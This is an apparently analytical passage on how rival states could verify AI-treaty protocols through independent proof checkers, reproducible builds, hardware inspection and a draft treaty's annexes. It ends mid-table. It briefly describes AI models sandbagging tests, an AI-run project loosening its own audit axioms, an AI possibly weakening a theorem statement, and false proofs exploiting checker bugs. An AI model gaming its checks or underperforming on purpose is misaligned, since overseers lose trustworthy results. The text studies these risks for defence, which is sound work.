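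Rival states could use paid outside examiners too, but would have to choose them differently. The Swiss cantons and their operator had chosen their own certifiers, and the remedy was to let a higher authority choose. Rival states have no such authority, so each could appoint and pay its own team, with both teams having the same access and the right to publish.

The two states can grant permission in stages without a higher authority, because each can withhold its own consent. The first tests could use an old model and harmless questions. Each later test could need new approval from both states, and they would move on to current models and secret questions only after an agreed number of tests without a serious fault. The Basel votes suggest that the states should also use the early stages to practise what to do when someone cannot unlock a key.

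## How each state could re-run the proofs with its own tools

Suppose M announces that a protocol verifier has proved every property on the list. There is no equivalent of the Swiss Chancellery to review the claim, so T has to confirm the proofs itself. The table lists T's options, starting with the one that requires the most trust in other people's software.

| What T does | What T still has to trust |
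|---|---|
| Runs M's copy of the verifier | Everything in that copy, including anything M added |
| Rebuilds the verifier from its source code | The source code and the compiler |
| Runs a different verifier on the same model | That verifier, and the translation of the model into its language |
| Writes a new verifier | The published method and T's own programmers |
| Checks a proof certificate with its own small program | That program |

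A proof certificate records a proof in enough detail that a small program, called a proof checker, can check it without searching for the proof again. Every option also depends on T's computer working properly, and none of them shows that the model matches the real protocol.

Researchers often make the first option easy by sharing their tools in a ready-made package. The one in *Artifact Appendix* contains three protocol verifiers and takes up about 250 megabytes. Using such a package is a good way to catch honest mistakes. But if M had prepared it, M could have altered the verifier to print "true" for any property.

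### Checking a proof without finding it

A checker is simpler than a search program because it never has to decide what to try next. Take four conditions on two yes-or-no values, `x` and `y`:

1. `x or y`
2. `x or not y`
3. `not x or y`
4. `not x or not y`

No choice of values meets all four. A certificate for this needs three more lines:

5. `x` (from 1 and 2)
6. `not x` (from 3 and 4)
7. Contradiction (from 5 and 6)

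Each new line combines two earlier ones that conflict on one value, and drops that value. With thousands of values, a search program has to find the useful pairs among an enormous number. The checker only has to confirm that each listed pair produces the listed line. If the search program is faulty or rigged, it may write a bad certificate, but a correct checker will reject it.

The same kind of reasoning settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. It asks whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with `a² + b² = c²` have the same colour. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains how to turn this into a formula. Each number gets a value that is true for red and false for blue, and each triple adds two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

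`(x3 or x4 or x5) and (not x3 or not x4 or not x5)`

which rule out all blue and all red. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a list of colours is enough to prove it. No colouring works up to 7,825, and a proof of that has to cover every possible colouring. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, found one in about two days on 800 processor cores. The full proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof and check it.

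*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a different search program and a checker that its developers had proved correct. The proof splits the problem into a million cases.

| Step | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Find the proof again | 508 days |
| Add details that help the checker | 871 days |
| Confirm that the million cases cover every possibility | 12 minutes |
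| Check every case | 2,608 days |

Checking took five times as long as finding the proof, so it is easier only in that the checker is a simpler program. The checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory, while adding the details took up to 1.6 gigabytes. T could well accept a slow checker if its engineers can read the whole program. Protocol proofs should be much smaller than this one, judging by the few hours Tamarin needed for 5G.

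The result still depends on whether the formula describes the problem correctly. Leaving out a triple would not invalidate the result, because if the remaining conditions contradict each other, so does the full set. But adding a false triple, such as 3, 4 and 6, could create a contradiction that the real problem doesn't have, and no checker would detect the error.

### Checkers for Lean

Lean is a program for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a small core program, the kernel, checks every proof, so users can ignore bugs in the much larger parts of Lean that help them write proofs. To protect against soundness bugs, which are errors that let the kernel accept a false statement, users can also replay the proof in an external checker, ideally one that shares no code with the kernel.

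T would have many checkers to choose from. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, listed 36, some of them variants of one another, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The site runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven accepted none, although several crashed or declined to judge some of the proofs. The other nine accepted between one and six. The official kernel needed about 34 minutes to check Lean's main mathematics library, and the fastest checker needed about one minute.

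How T uses a checker also matters. *AXLE* (2026) describes a simple check that assumes every part of a proof has passed through the kernel. A dishonest author can pass this check by switching the kernel off and adding a false statement directly. A stricter tool starts from a clean state and sends every part of the proof through the kernel.

### Soundness bugs found in 2026

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. In 2026 people began using AI models to search Lean 4 for bugs and found several within a few months.

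On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the explanation by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. The official kernel accepted the proof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. nanoda checked that part but overlooked a wrong name in one kind of expression. The proof used that kind of expression in the part the kernel didn't check. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the proof, and nanoda's bug had already been fixed.

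In September, Lean (2026) reported three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by OpenAI's internal models. Other checkers did not always catch the bugs in the official kernel.

| Bug in the official kernel | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a definition (July) | An old nanoda accepted the false proof because of its own bug; lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel |
| Results of comparisons depended on earlier comparisons (September) | nanoda rejected the false proofs |
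| Missing check on what counts as a proposition (September) | nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug |
| Overflowing counter in memory management (September) | Checkers that do not use Lean's own runtime were unaffected |

lean4lean is a direct descendant of the official kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". Yet it apparently escaped a bug that nanoda, an independent program, shared with the kernel. T therefore cannot choose a second checker by its ancestry alone.

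A bug outside the kernel can be just as misleading. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The company's researchers had exploited a bug in how Lean cuts up text. If T relied on the on-screen result, a careful review of the kernel would not protect it.

Other proof systems have had similar problems. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (2023) reports that rewriting the checker of Mizar, an older system whose source code was not public, exposed four ways to prove a false statement. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025), an effort to prove a Lean checker correct, revealed another soundness bug.

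A second checker protects well against honest mistakes. But M could look for a bug in each program and write one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz proof did. T could make this much harder by keeping its checker secret. If the secret checker rejected a proof, T could point to the faulty line and engineers from both sides could examine it by hand, so M would not have to trust T. Both states should also keep every certificate so they can recheck old proofs whenever someone fixes a bug.

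### Why protocol verifiers are harder to check

ProVerif and Tamarin do not offer anything as convenient as a Lean proof. Cheval, Jacomme and colleagues, in *SAPIC+*, describe how the two programs reason. ProVerif turns the protocol into rules about what the attacker can learn, such as

`attacker(m) and attacker(pk) => attacker(aenc(m, pk))`

which means that an attacker who knows a message and a public key can encrypt the message. ProVerif keeps combining rules and simplifying the results. If the finished set gives the attacker no way to learn `q`, the questions stay secret. Tamarin works backwards. It assumes that the property fails, and then looks for every sequence of events that could have led to the failure. If each sequence ends in a contradiction, the property holds.

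ProVerif's finished set of rules could in principle serve as a certificate, since a small program could confirm that combining the rules yields nothing new, but ProVerif does not come with such a program. Tamarin can save its proof as a tree of steps and recheck it later, but it uses the same code to build and check the proof, so a bug that produced a faulty proof could also make the check accept it.

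Both programs have had bugs of this kind. Delaune (2026), in *Formal Verification of Security Protocols*, reports a soundness issue in Tamarin caused by an optimisation for exclusive-or, an operation that combines two strings of bits. With the optimisation switched off, Tamarin often failed to finish, so its developers had to revise the method. Bruno Blanchet's *New release*, the announcement of ProVerif 2.04, lists a fix to the step that discards redundant rules, which had sometimes wrongly removed facts about the attacker's knowledge. The announcement does not mention any resulting false proof.

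A newer verifier, Verifpal, did miss attacks. In September 2026 its developer, Symbolic Software (2026), published an audit that began with seven known problem cases: three missed attacks, three false alarms, and one correct but misleading verdict. Verifpal raised some false alarms because it took a value the attacker had learned by tampering with one run and used it in a run without tampering. The auditors confirmed two of the corrections with other tools. Tamarin proved a property that Verifpal had wrongly rejected, and ProVerif found an attack that Verifpal had missed.

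Two research tools produce protocol proofs that Isabelle can check with its own small kernel. The researchers who repaired the ISO/IEC 9798 protocols developed scyther-proof and used it for their proofs. PSPSP, by Andreas Hess, Sebastian Mödersheim and colleagues, handles protocols that keep records between runs. It computes a finite description of everything the attacker could ever learn. Isabelle then checks that no protocol step produces anything outside that description and that it contains no attack.

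These tools handle fewer kinds of protocol than ProVerif and Tamarin. PSPSP also assumes that the attacker never passes off one type of message as another, so its proof would not cover the attack in which M disguises a signed score as a signed public key. The proof does hold against such attacks if every type of message has a distinct form, so numbering the signed messages would help here too. M and T could design their protocol to suit one of these tools from the start. The protocol would be somewhat plainer, but each state could check the proof in Isabelle.

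### One model for three verifiers

Until such a proof exists, M and T could compare the results of several verifiers. SAPIC+ translates one model for ProVerif, Tamarin and DeepSec. DeepSec checks whether an attacker can tell two situations apart. It covers only a fixed number of runs, but it always finishes given enough time and memory.

Translating by hand is risky because similar-looking text can mean different things in different tools. Suppose a model accepts messages that match the pattern `(x, x, y)`. Tamarin requires the first two values to be equal, whereas ProVerif accepts three different values and replaces the first `x` with the second. If T used such a pattern to check that the random number in M's reply matches the one it sent, the check would work in Tamarin but not in ProVerif. SAPIC+ forbids patterns that use the same variable twice in this way.

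Cheval and colleagues proved that a property holds in the original model exactly when it holds in the translation, provided the model and the property meet certain conditions. For ProVerif, a property may change only once between "for all" and "there exists", as in "for every accepted result, there exists an earlier submission". For Tamarin, the model's if-statements must not contain operations that can fail, such as some kinds of decryption. Where ProVerif lacks full support for a cryptographic operation, SAPIC+ approximates it, so a proof may cover a weaker attacker than the one in the threat model.

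The proofs of these results are long and written on paper, and one extends an earlier 40-page proof. A programming error in the translator could still change the model. The translator is now part of Tamarin, so even if M used Tamarin and T used ProVerif, they would share some code. T could rely less on the shared code by writing its own translator and comparing the outputs, or by having engineers read the translated model line by line.

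The tools will not always reach the same outcome. If ProVerif proves a property and Tamarin is still running a week later, the two have not contradicted each other. The states could then take these steps:

1. Check that both tools received the same property and the same assumptions about the attacker.
2. Guide Tamarin's search by hand, or add intermediate statements for it to prove first.
3. Look for attacks in a smaller version with only a few runs. DeepSec can do this for some privacy properties. Finding nothing does not rule out an attack that needs more runs.
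4. If Tamarin still does not finish, record in the annex that only ProVerif has proved the property.

Cheval and colleagues also sped up their work by letting one tool assume statements that another had proved. M and T should do this sparingly, because each assumed statement again depends on a single tool. For the same reason, they should not copy the default behaviour of tamarin-troop, a script that Tamarin's *toolchains* describes. The script runs several verifiers at once and stops the others as soon as one finishes. That saves time for a researcher who trusts all the verifiers, but M and T would want to see every result.

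### Verification tools in China and Russia

A state that distrusts foreign verifiers could build its own. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China created SmartVerif, which uses machine learning to decide which step of a protocol proof to try next. SmartVerif extends Tamarin, so it inherits Tamarin's rules of reasoning and any bugs in them. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences developed AstraVer, which builds on the French tools Frama-C and Why3 and proves properties of C programs rather than protocols. The institute has used it on a security module of Astra Linux, a Russian operating system.

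Writing a mature verifier from scratch takes years, so building on a foreign tool is sensible. But rivals that do this will share some code, and an error in it could affect both. Writing a checker for a common certificate format is a much smaller project, and the experience with Mizar suggests that a state that does so may find errors nobody had noticed.

### From source code to a running program

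Even if T has read every line of a checker's source code, its computer runs a compiled file that people can't easily read. M and T can build the checker separately and compare the fingerprints of the compiled files if the build is reproducible, which means that the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Many builds are not reproducible because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name, or because the computer processes files in a different order each time. To make a build reproducible, the developers have to set a constant date, remove the folder names, sort the files and list the exact version of every tool.

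However, the fingerprints will match only if both states use the same compiler. If that compiler is rigged, both will produce the same rigged program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made this danger famous in 1984. A rigged compiler can recognise the source code of a chosen program, such as the checker, and add a hidden function. It can also recognise the compiler's own source code and add the same trick to the next version. Nobody who reads the source code of either program will find anything wrong.

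*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) studies a way to detect this. Suppose T suspects compiler A, which its developers produced by compiling A's source code with A itself.

1. T compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, B. The result is a new compiler, A1.
2. T compiles A's source code again, this time with A1. The result is A2.
3. T compares A2 with A.

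A1 will not be identical to A, because A and B translate source code differently. But A and A1 come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. A2 should therefore match A exactly. If it does, A's source code describes everything in A, unless B added the same trick.

Compiler B can be slow or old, as long as it compiles compiler A's source code correctly. State T could use a compiler from its own institutes, and State M could repeat the test with another. The build of A has to be reproducible first, because a stray date can cause a mismatch even if nobody rigged A. If the results match, T would still have to read A's source code to check that it is harmless.

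If the checker is small, T has the simpler option of writing it directly in assembly code, which avoids the compiler altogether. One of the checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena is written this way. T could also run the checker on several unrelated processors, perhaps including simple chips like those Kütt and Glaser proposed for measuring plutonium. A chip designer would then have to anticipate the checker and rig every one of those processors to change its answer.

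### Proving the same statement

Both states can have perfect proof checkers and still disagree about what they have proved. A property that looks the same in two files may depend on different definitions, and sometimes a definition makes the property useless.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) examined collections of problems for AI systems that write Lean proofs, and found hazards of this kind. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so `2 - 3` is also zero. Suppose the annex allows M a certain number of test runs, and the property list requires that M never exceed it:

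`allowed - used >= 0`

In Lean, `allowed - used >= 0` is always true if `allowed` and `used` are natural numbers. With three runs allowed and five used, `3 - 5` is zero, so the check passes. The condition `used <= allowed` correctly fails in this case, although it looks equivalent.

A statement can also be true only because its condition is never met. If a mistake in the protocol model means T can never accept a result, every property of the form "if T accepts, then ..." holds automatically. M and T should therefore require proof that an honest run can finish. Cheval and colleagues recommend such checks before any long proof, although they note that ProVerif sometimes has trouble confirming that a successful run exists.

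Rute (2025) proposed a way to handle untrusted proofs in Lean. One party writes a reference copy of the theorem, the other supplies the proof, and a program checks that the proof proves exactly that theorem. M and T could write the reference copy together, including every definition it uses, and each keep a signed copy. Each state's checker would take the statement from that state's own copy, no matter who supplied the proof.

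Comparing statements is harder when the states use different tools. *Cross tool semantics for protocol security goals* offers a common language for goals in ProVerif and CPSA, another protocol verifier, and defines when a model in one tool corresponds to a model in the other. If a goal holds in the kind of model CPSA uses, it also holds in a corresponding ProVerif model. The reverse is proven only for some goals, so M and T would have to check whether theirs are among them.

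### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write long formal proofs, which could make specifications much easier to update. If guiding Tamarin through proofs like those for 5G took an AI model only days, M and T could ask for a new proof with every proposed repair. Neither would have to trust the AI, because a checker applies the same rules to a proof whoever wrote it.

People would still have to read the statements. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes AI-produced results that fill 249 pages. The accompanying file lists twelve main statements and the axioms each proof uses, so a reader who trusts the checker can concentrate on those twelve. According to the file, AI agents had reviewed the work, but peer review had not begun.

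A change to a theorem's statement can be easy to overlook. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an AI-run project to formalise a difficult theorem. The theorem at one point relied on a premise that nobody had yet proved in Lean, so the project made the premise an explicit condition, and the statement became "if the premise is true, then the result follows". An automatic audit lists the axioms behind a proof but does not detect added conditions, so other checks and mathematicians have to catch them. Elsewhere in the project, the audit's list of permitted axioms was loosened, and another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later.

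An AI model struggling with M and T's protocol could do the same. It might replace "the questions stay secret" with "if M starts only one enclave, the questions stay secret", and every checker would accept the proof. T's copy of the statement would expose the change, provided T wrote that copy before the AI started work.

AI also makes it easier to write false proofs that exploit checkers. Besides OpenAI's three discoveries, Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding a kernel bug in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. M and T should assume that the other side will run similar searches against any checker it can read.

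The specification should be short enough for people to review in full. In each state, engineers who did not help write it could draft the annex's examples of runs that violate each property. If the engineers from M and T describe different runs, the states have found a disagreement that no checker would have revealed.

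## Draft AI agreements and the technical annexes they leave open

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but somebody first has to write the protocol and build the machines that run it. Several groups have proposed how rival states might share that work in an agreement on AI. They disagree most about hardware, because one side can't easily inspect an advanced chip that the other side supplied. A complete draft treaty also exists, but it leaves many technical details to annexes that its drafters did not write.

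### Six layers of verification

T learns only part of what it needs to know by testing one model, since M might have a better one elsewhere. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, T needs to know that M trained the model as it claims and that the model has the required properties. For undeclared computing, T needs to know that M has accounted for everything its known data centres do and that it has no hidden ones.

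After interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
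| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Each state spies on the other | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

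The layers, like the four Swiss control components, add much less protection if a single fault can defeat several of them. For example, if the taps and the sensors send their data to the same trusted cluster, M could defeat both by compromising that cluster.

M and T's enclave test belongs to the first layer, where trust in hardware is hardest to establish. Baker and colleagues write that hardware needs the most protection when it comes from an untrusted supplier and the state under inspection operates it. M's enclave could meet both conditions. With taps or sensors, T could use equipment from suppliers it trusts, or run the same calculation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results.

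### Inspecting the whole machine

Baker and colleagues set out four tasks for every part of such a machine. The supplier discloses the design, the other side confirms that the real part matches it, experts look for weaknesses, and someone fixes any they find.

Software is the easier case because M and T do not need a general-purpose operating system. They could use a small hypervisor, a program that isolates the other programs on a machine, and an operating system reduced to what the test requires. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, while some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. Programmers might even prove that such a small system meets its specification, as the developers of the operating system seL4 did in 2009. M and T would need this proof as well as the one for their protocol, because a correct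 protocol on a faulty operating system can still leak the questions.

T also has to compare the fingerprint in an attestation with a reference value, which normally comes from the chip's maker. This is a problem if nobody trusts the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states produce the reference together, by simulating a correct start-up inside a protected environment that hides M's private code from T. However, that environment must run on hardware that T has some other reason to trust. The firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, also reports its own fingerprint, so malicious firmware can hide itself, much like Thompson's rigged compiler, by reporting the expected one. To rule that out, someone may have to read the chip's memory with a microscope.

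The same method could in principle check the whole chip. Engineers would strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the disclosed design. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, but a laboratory can save time by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. Even if the reconstructed circuit matches the disclosed design, T still has to check that design for backdoors.

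Harack, Trager and colleagues are more doubtful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They know of no way to inspect a leading AI chip without destroying it, or to prove that two chips are identical. A chip taken apart for inspection may therefore differ from the one that runs the test. They conclude that states would have to either oversee the production of AI chips together or rely on simpler chips placed around them, and that manufacturers would resist joint oversight to protect their trade secrets.

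### Building a part that both blocs trust

One proposal for such a simpler chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. The processor can report what the AI chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a paper commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, considers how rival states could come to trust a flexHEG.

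The rival states could examine an existing chip design, which is cheaper than making a new one. But commercial chip makers rush their products to market and design them to resist weaker attackers than a hostile state. Open-source security chips such as OpenTitan look more promising, though Aarne and Petrie still worry about subtle weaknesses like those people suspected in the NSA's Dual EC.

The states could instead design the part together and justify every choice as they go. A backdoor is harder to hide if a colleague from the other side keeps asking why a number is 37 and not 36. ISO delegates wanted this sort of explanation from the designers of Simon and Speck.

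If the states can't work together that closely, each bloc could build its own processor to a common specification. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each state would then have to trust only its own processor. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost could be tolerable, with security adding perhaps 10% to the cost of a device instead of 5%.

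This arrangement needs a precise specification. If a sentence in it has two reasonable readings, the two processors may produce different outputs and lock a compliant device. A state could also make its processor produce a different output on purpose to stop a test, then blame the wording. With a formal specification, engineers could calculate the correct output for the disputed input and see which processor was wrong.

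Aarne and Petrie think formal verification is well suited to software and the logical design of a chip, but much less so to physical defences such as the case around the processors. They therefore favour designing the case jointly, or putting one bloc's case inside the other's.

They also propose that inspectors test about one finished device in every 1,000. If an attacker slips 1,000 rigged devices into production, the chance that inspectors pick at least one is

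`1 - (1 - 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%`

That is useful against a state that needs thousands of rigged chips to train a forbidden model. But Aarne and Petrie note that one rigged device may be enough to steal a model, and the inspectors have only a 0.1% chance of picking it. Another of their proposals, assigning devices to customers at random, would protect M better. If one device in 1,000 is rigged, it has also only a 0.1% chance of ending up in the enclave with M's weights.

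### A data centre that neither side controls

M and T's protocol puts the enclave in M's building, where M can attack the hardware. Harack and colleagues would move the test to a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, that both states inspect and guard. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Equipment in M's data centre publishes cryptographic commitments, which fix M's models and data without revealing them.
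2. M sends the model to the neutral data centre, which checks it against the commitment.
3. Both states review the testing code. T adds its secret questions.
4. The data centre runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

In normal operation, nothing enters or leaves without both states' consent. Each state might also reserve the right to erase or destroy every memory device in the building, in case someone attacks it to steal the secrets inside. However, M would have to let its weights leave the country, which it might consider riskier than letting T inspect a building at home.

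The commitments in step 1 could come from security features in the AI chips or from separate network equipment. If the states can't agree on one network device, Harack and colleagues suggest installing two independently designed devices that must produce the same commitments. Only M's device would keep a readable copy of the data. Simmons's seismic stations similarly used one signing device from each side.

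M still has a problem in step 3, because T's questions are secret and might be designed to draw out details of how M trained its model rather than to test for weapons knowledge. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing tests that examine other tests, so that M could get evidence about the purpose of T's questions without reading them. They accept that such tests may never be perfect.

A human assessor could settle the hardest cases by reading the secret material and giving a yes-or-no answer, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building. But nobody can erase a person's memory as they can a computer's, so in an extreme case the assessor might have to live in isolation for years.

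Monitoring equipment can leak secrets too. According to Harack and colleagues, someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when its security features are on. T could therefore spy on M's model through a power meter it installed to count M's computing. Averages over longer periods are much safer. An annex would have to state how often the meter takes readings, and the threat model would have to treat the meter as a way for data to leave the building.

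### How long the technology would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates for dozens of verification methods, while Harack and colleagues give estimates for whole systems.

| What states would need | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Basic verification at a few important data centres | About 1 year, as a crash programme | Harack and colleagues |
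| Stronger verification of more computing | 1–3 years of intense effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running parts of declared training in a trusted data centre | 1–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEGs that can see what a chip is doing | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |

These figures assume that governments make a serious effort, so time spent waiting does not count toward them. Baker and colleagues give no overall date, but expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Aarne and Petrie also give no number of years, but think a basic version of their system could spread fairly quickly.

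Harack and colleagues also say they do not know whether anyone can build a neutral data centre that is secure enough. They write that no civilian AI data centre is thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state. Some of the technology has improved since Scher and Thiergart wrote. In 2024, the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chip worked on only one chip at a time, which ruled out very large models. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA advertised its next generation, Blackwell, as able to protect large clusters, but they warn that NVIDIA did not intend the H100's protection to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

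Better hardware would not improve T's questions. Scher and Thiergart point out that a developer can train a model to deliberately do badly on a test, or the model may do so by itself. They call for proof that a test has drawn out everything a model can do, but say such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. T could then receive an authentic score from the right model on its own secret questions and still learn little about how dangerous the model is.

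### A draft treaty without its annexes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numerical limits are guesses.

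Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft restricts computing power instead. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations (individual calculations). States must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a new International Superintelligence Agency. They must also put every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips under the agency's supervision.

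The draft leaves these points wholly or partly to annexes:

| Point left open | What a formal specification could cover | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI chip | Thresholds for speed | Whether someone designed the chip "primarily" for AI |
| List of chip-making equipment | A list that software can check shipments against | Machines nobody thought to list |
| Elected seats on the agency's Executive Council | The number of seats and the voting rules | What counts as fair representation of each region |
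| Monitoring of reported training runs | Who sends code and copies of the model, and when | Which behaviour is "worrisome" |
| Destruction of old chips | The records from removal to final certificate | Whether the chip is really beyond repair |
| Monitoring of chip production | Custody of every known chip from factory to data centre | Factories that nobody has found |
| Support for research on verification | Very little | How hard a state has tried |

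Formal methods suit the records best. For instance, the draft treats a broken chip as working until the agency certifies its destruction. If `c` is a chip, the rule could be

`event(removed(c)) ==> event(certified(c))`

meaning that a chip leaves the register only after the agency has issued its certificate. A protocol verifier could check whether a state can forge or reuse a certificate. An inspector would still have to watch the chip go into the shredder.

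The draft's numerical limits would benefit from the same treatment. One paragraph bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations, which rules out a run of 5 × 10^23. But under the next paragraph, states must report "any training run" between 10^22 and 10^24, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The same run can therefore be both banned and approved. Lawyers might resolve this by giving the ban priority, but a program that searched the rules for such a run would find it before anyone signed.

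The draft also does not define when one run ends and another begins. A state could train a model in 100 stages, each just below 10^22 operations, and reach almost 10^24 without reporting anything. To prevent this, the annex would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

Units are another source of mistakes. The draft rates a single H100 at 15,840 on one scale of computing performance and gives the speed of 16 H100s as 15,840 trillion operations a second. Someone who copied the number with the wrong unit could set the limit at one chip instead of 16. A formal language that attaches a unit to every number would reject the error.

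### Who could change the methods

The draft's verification article lists possible methods, including inspectors, cameras, power measurements, chip features and repeating declared work at the agency's own facility. The agency's technical staff would choose and update the methods, subject to the Executive Council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

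If the council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could change how the agency inspects a country that objects. In New START's commission, neither side could outvote the other. The draft's procedure would speed up repairs to a flawed protocol, but M would have to accept that other countries might change the rules for protecting its weights.

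In an emergency, the agency's director can immediately change the limits on training, cluster size and research for 30 days, but not the verification methods. If the agency decides that its methods no longer give enough assurance, the draft requires the affected chips to be switched off and kept off under supervision. This would give M a strong reason to help repair the protocol quickly, but a rival that discovered a flaw could also time its announcement to shut down M's data centres.

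Under the draft, agency officials would test models at supervised sites, and T would not bring its own secret questions. Governments might learn only which tests the officials ran and a summary of the results. M and T would not have to write a protocol for a two-sided test, but both would have to trust the agency's staff. The agency would also need a way to prove to each of them that nobody on its staff was working for the other.

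### Specifying safe behaviour

M and T's specification describes messages between machines. A more ambitious idea is to specify what an AI system may do in the world and prove that it will comply. Scher and Thiergart call research agendas of this kind "Provably Safe AI" and cite work by Dalrymple and colleagues. Researchers would formally verify AI agents and the AI systems that oversee them against safety specifications that people helped design. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take 3 to 15 years.

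For rival states, the attraction is that a proof could replace much of the testing. T would not have to guess which questions might reveal dangerous behaviour if M could prove that the behaviour never occurs. But the states would first have to agree on what to prove. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an example of a rule that countries might adopt, that a model will not carry out a military first strike. In the notation used for protocols, T might write

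`event(strike(M, T)) ==> event(strike(T, M))`

so that M's system strikes T only if T has already struck M. The formula is short because it does not define `strike`. M and T would have to decide whether the word covers jamming a radar, breaking into a command network or attacking an ally. They would also have to decide what happens if M's sensors wrongly report an attack. If the rule depends on what the sensors report, a false alarm permits a real strike. If it depends on what T has actually done, M's system can't always know whether it may respond. A proof checker has no way to choose between these rules, and the two governments may have opposite preferences.

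This is a serious objection to specifications of behaviour in general, but it is weaker when the rule is narrow. Engineers can define a limit on the data that leaves a group of chips, and either state can measure it. Baker and colleagues similarly ask how states could verify a technical rule, and treat whether the rule makes anyone safer as a separate problem. M and T could likewise agree on a proof that T received the true score without agreeing on what score is safe.

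Scher and Thiergart also consider training AI systems to follow an agreed specification, without a proof. They think this could work for present systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. They estimate "1–100? years".

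## A worked annex for testing a secret model with secret questions

The author devised the annex below. No government has proposed it, and no protocol verifier has checked it. It combines repairs from the earlier cases into one protocol for M and T, and it lets the reader count the protections that fail when someone steals a key or opens the chip.

In another test of Google's model, Trask and colleagues worked with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and used private prompts about harmful content in that country. Speed is not a serious obstacle to such tests. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting traffic between a processor and an AI chip slowed a small Llama model by less than 7% and a larger one hardly at all.

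### The protocol in six steps

As before, E is the enclave in M's data centre, `skC` is the chip's signing key and `h` is the fingerprint of the agreed code. M's weights are `w` and T's questions are `q`. For each run, M picks a random number `s` and T picks another, `t`. Before sending any secrets, the states fill in a run sheet:

`R = (id, M, T, h, c, d)`

The run number `id` is new each time. The sheet names the host first and the inspector second, so nobody can reuse it when the states swap roles. The last two entries, `c = hash(w, s)` and `d = hash(q, t)`, are commitments to the two secrets. Without the random numbers `s` and `t`, M could hash a guessed list of questions and compare the result with `d`. T could likewise hash a model it already had and compare the result with `c` to find out whether M's model was a copy.

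| Step | Message | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. M to T | `c` | Nothing yet; T copies `c` onto the sheet |
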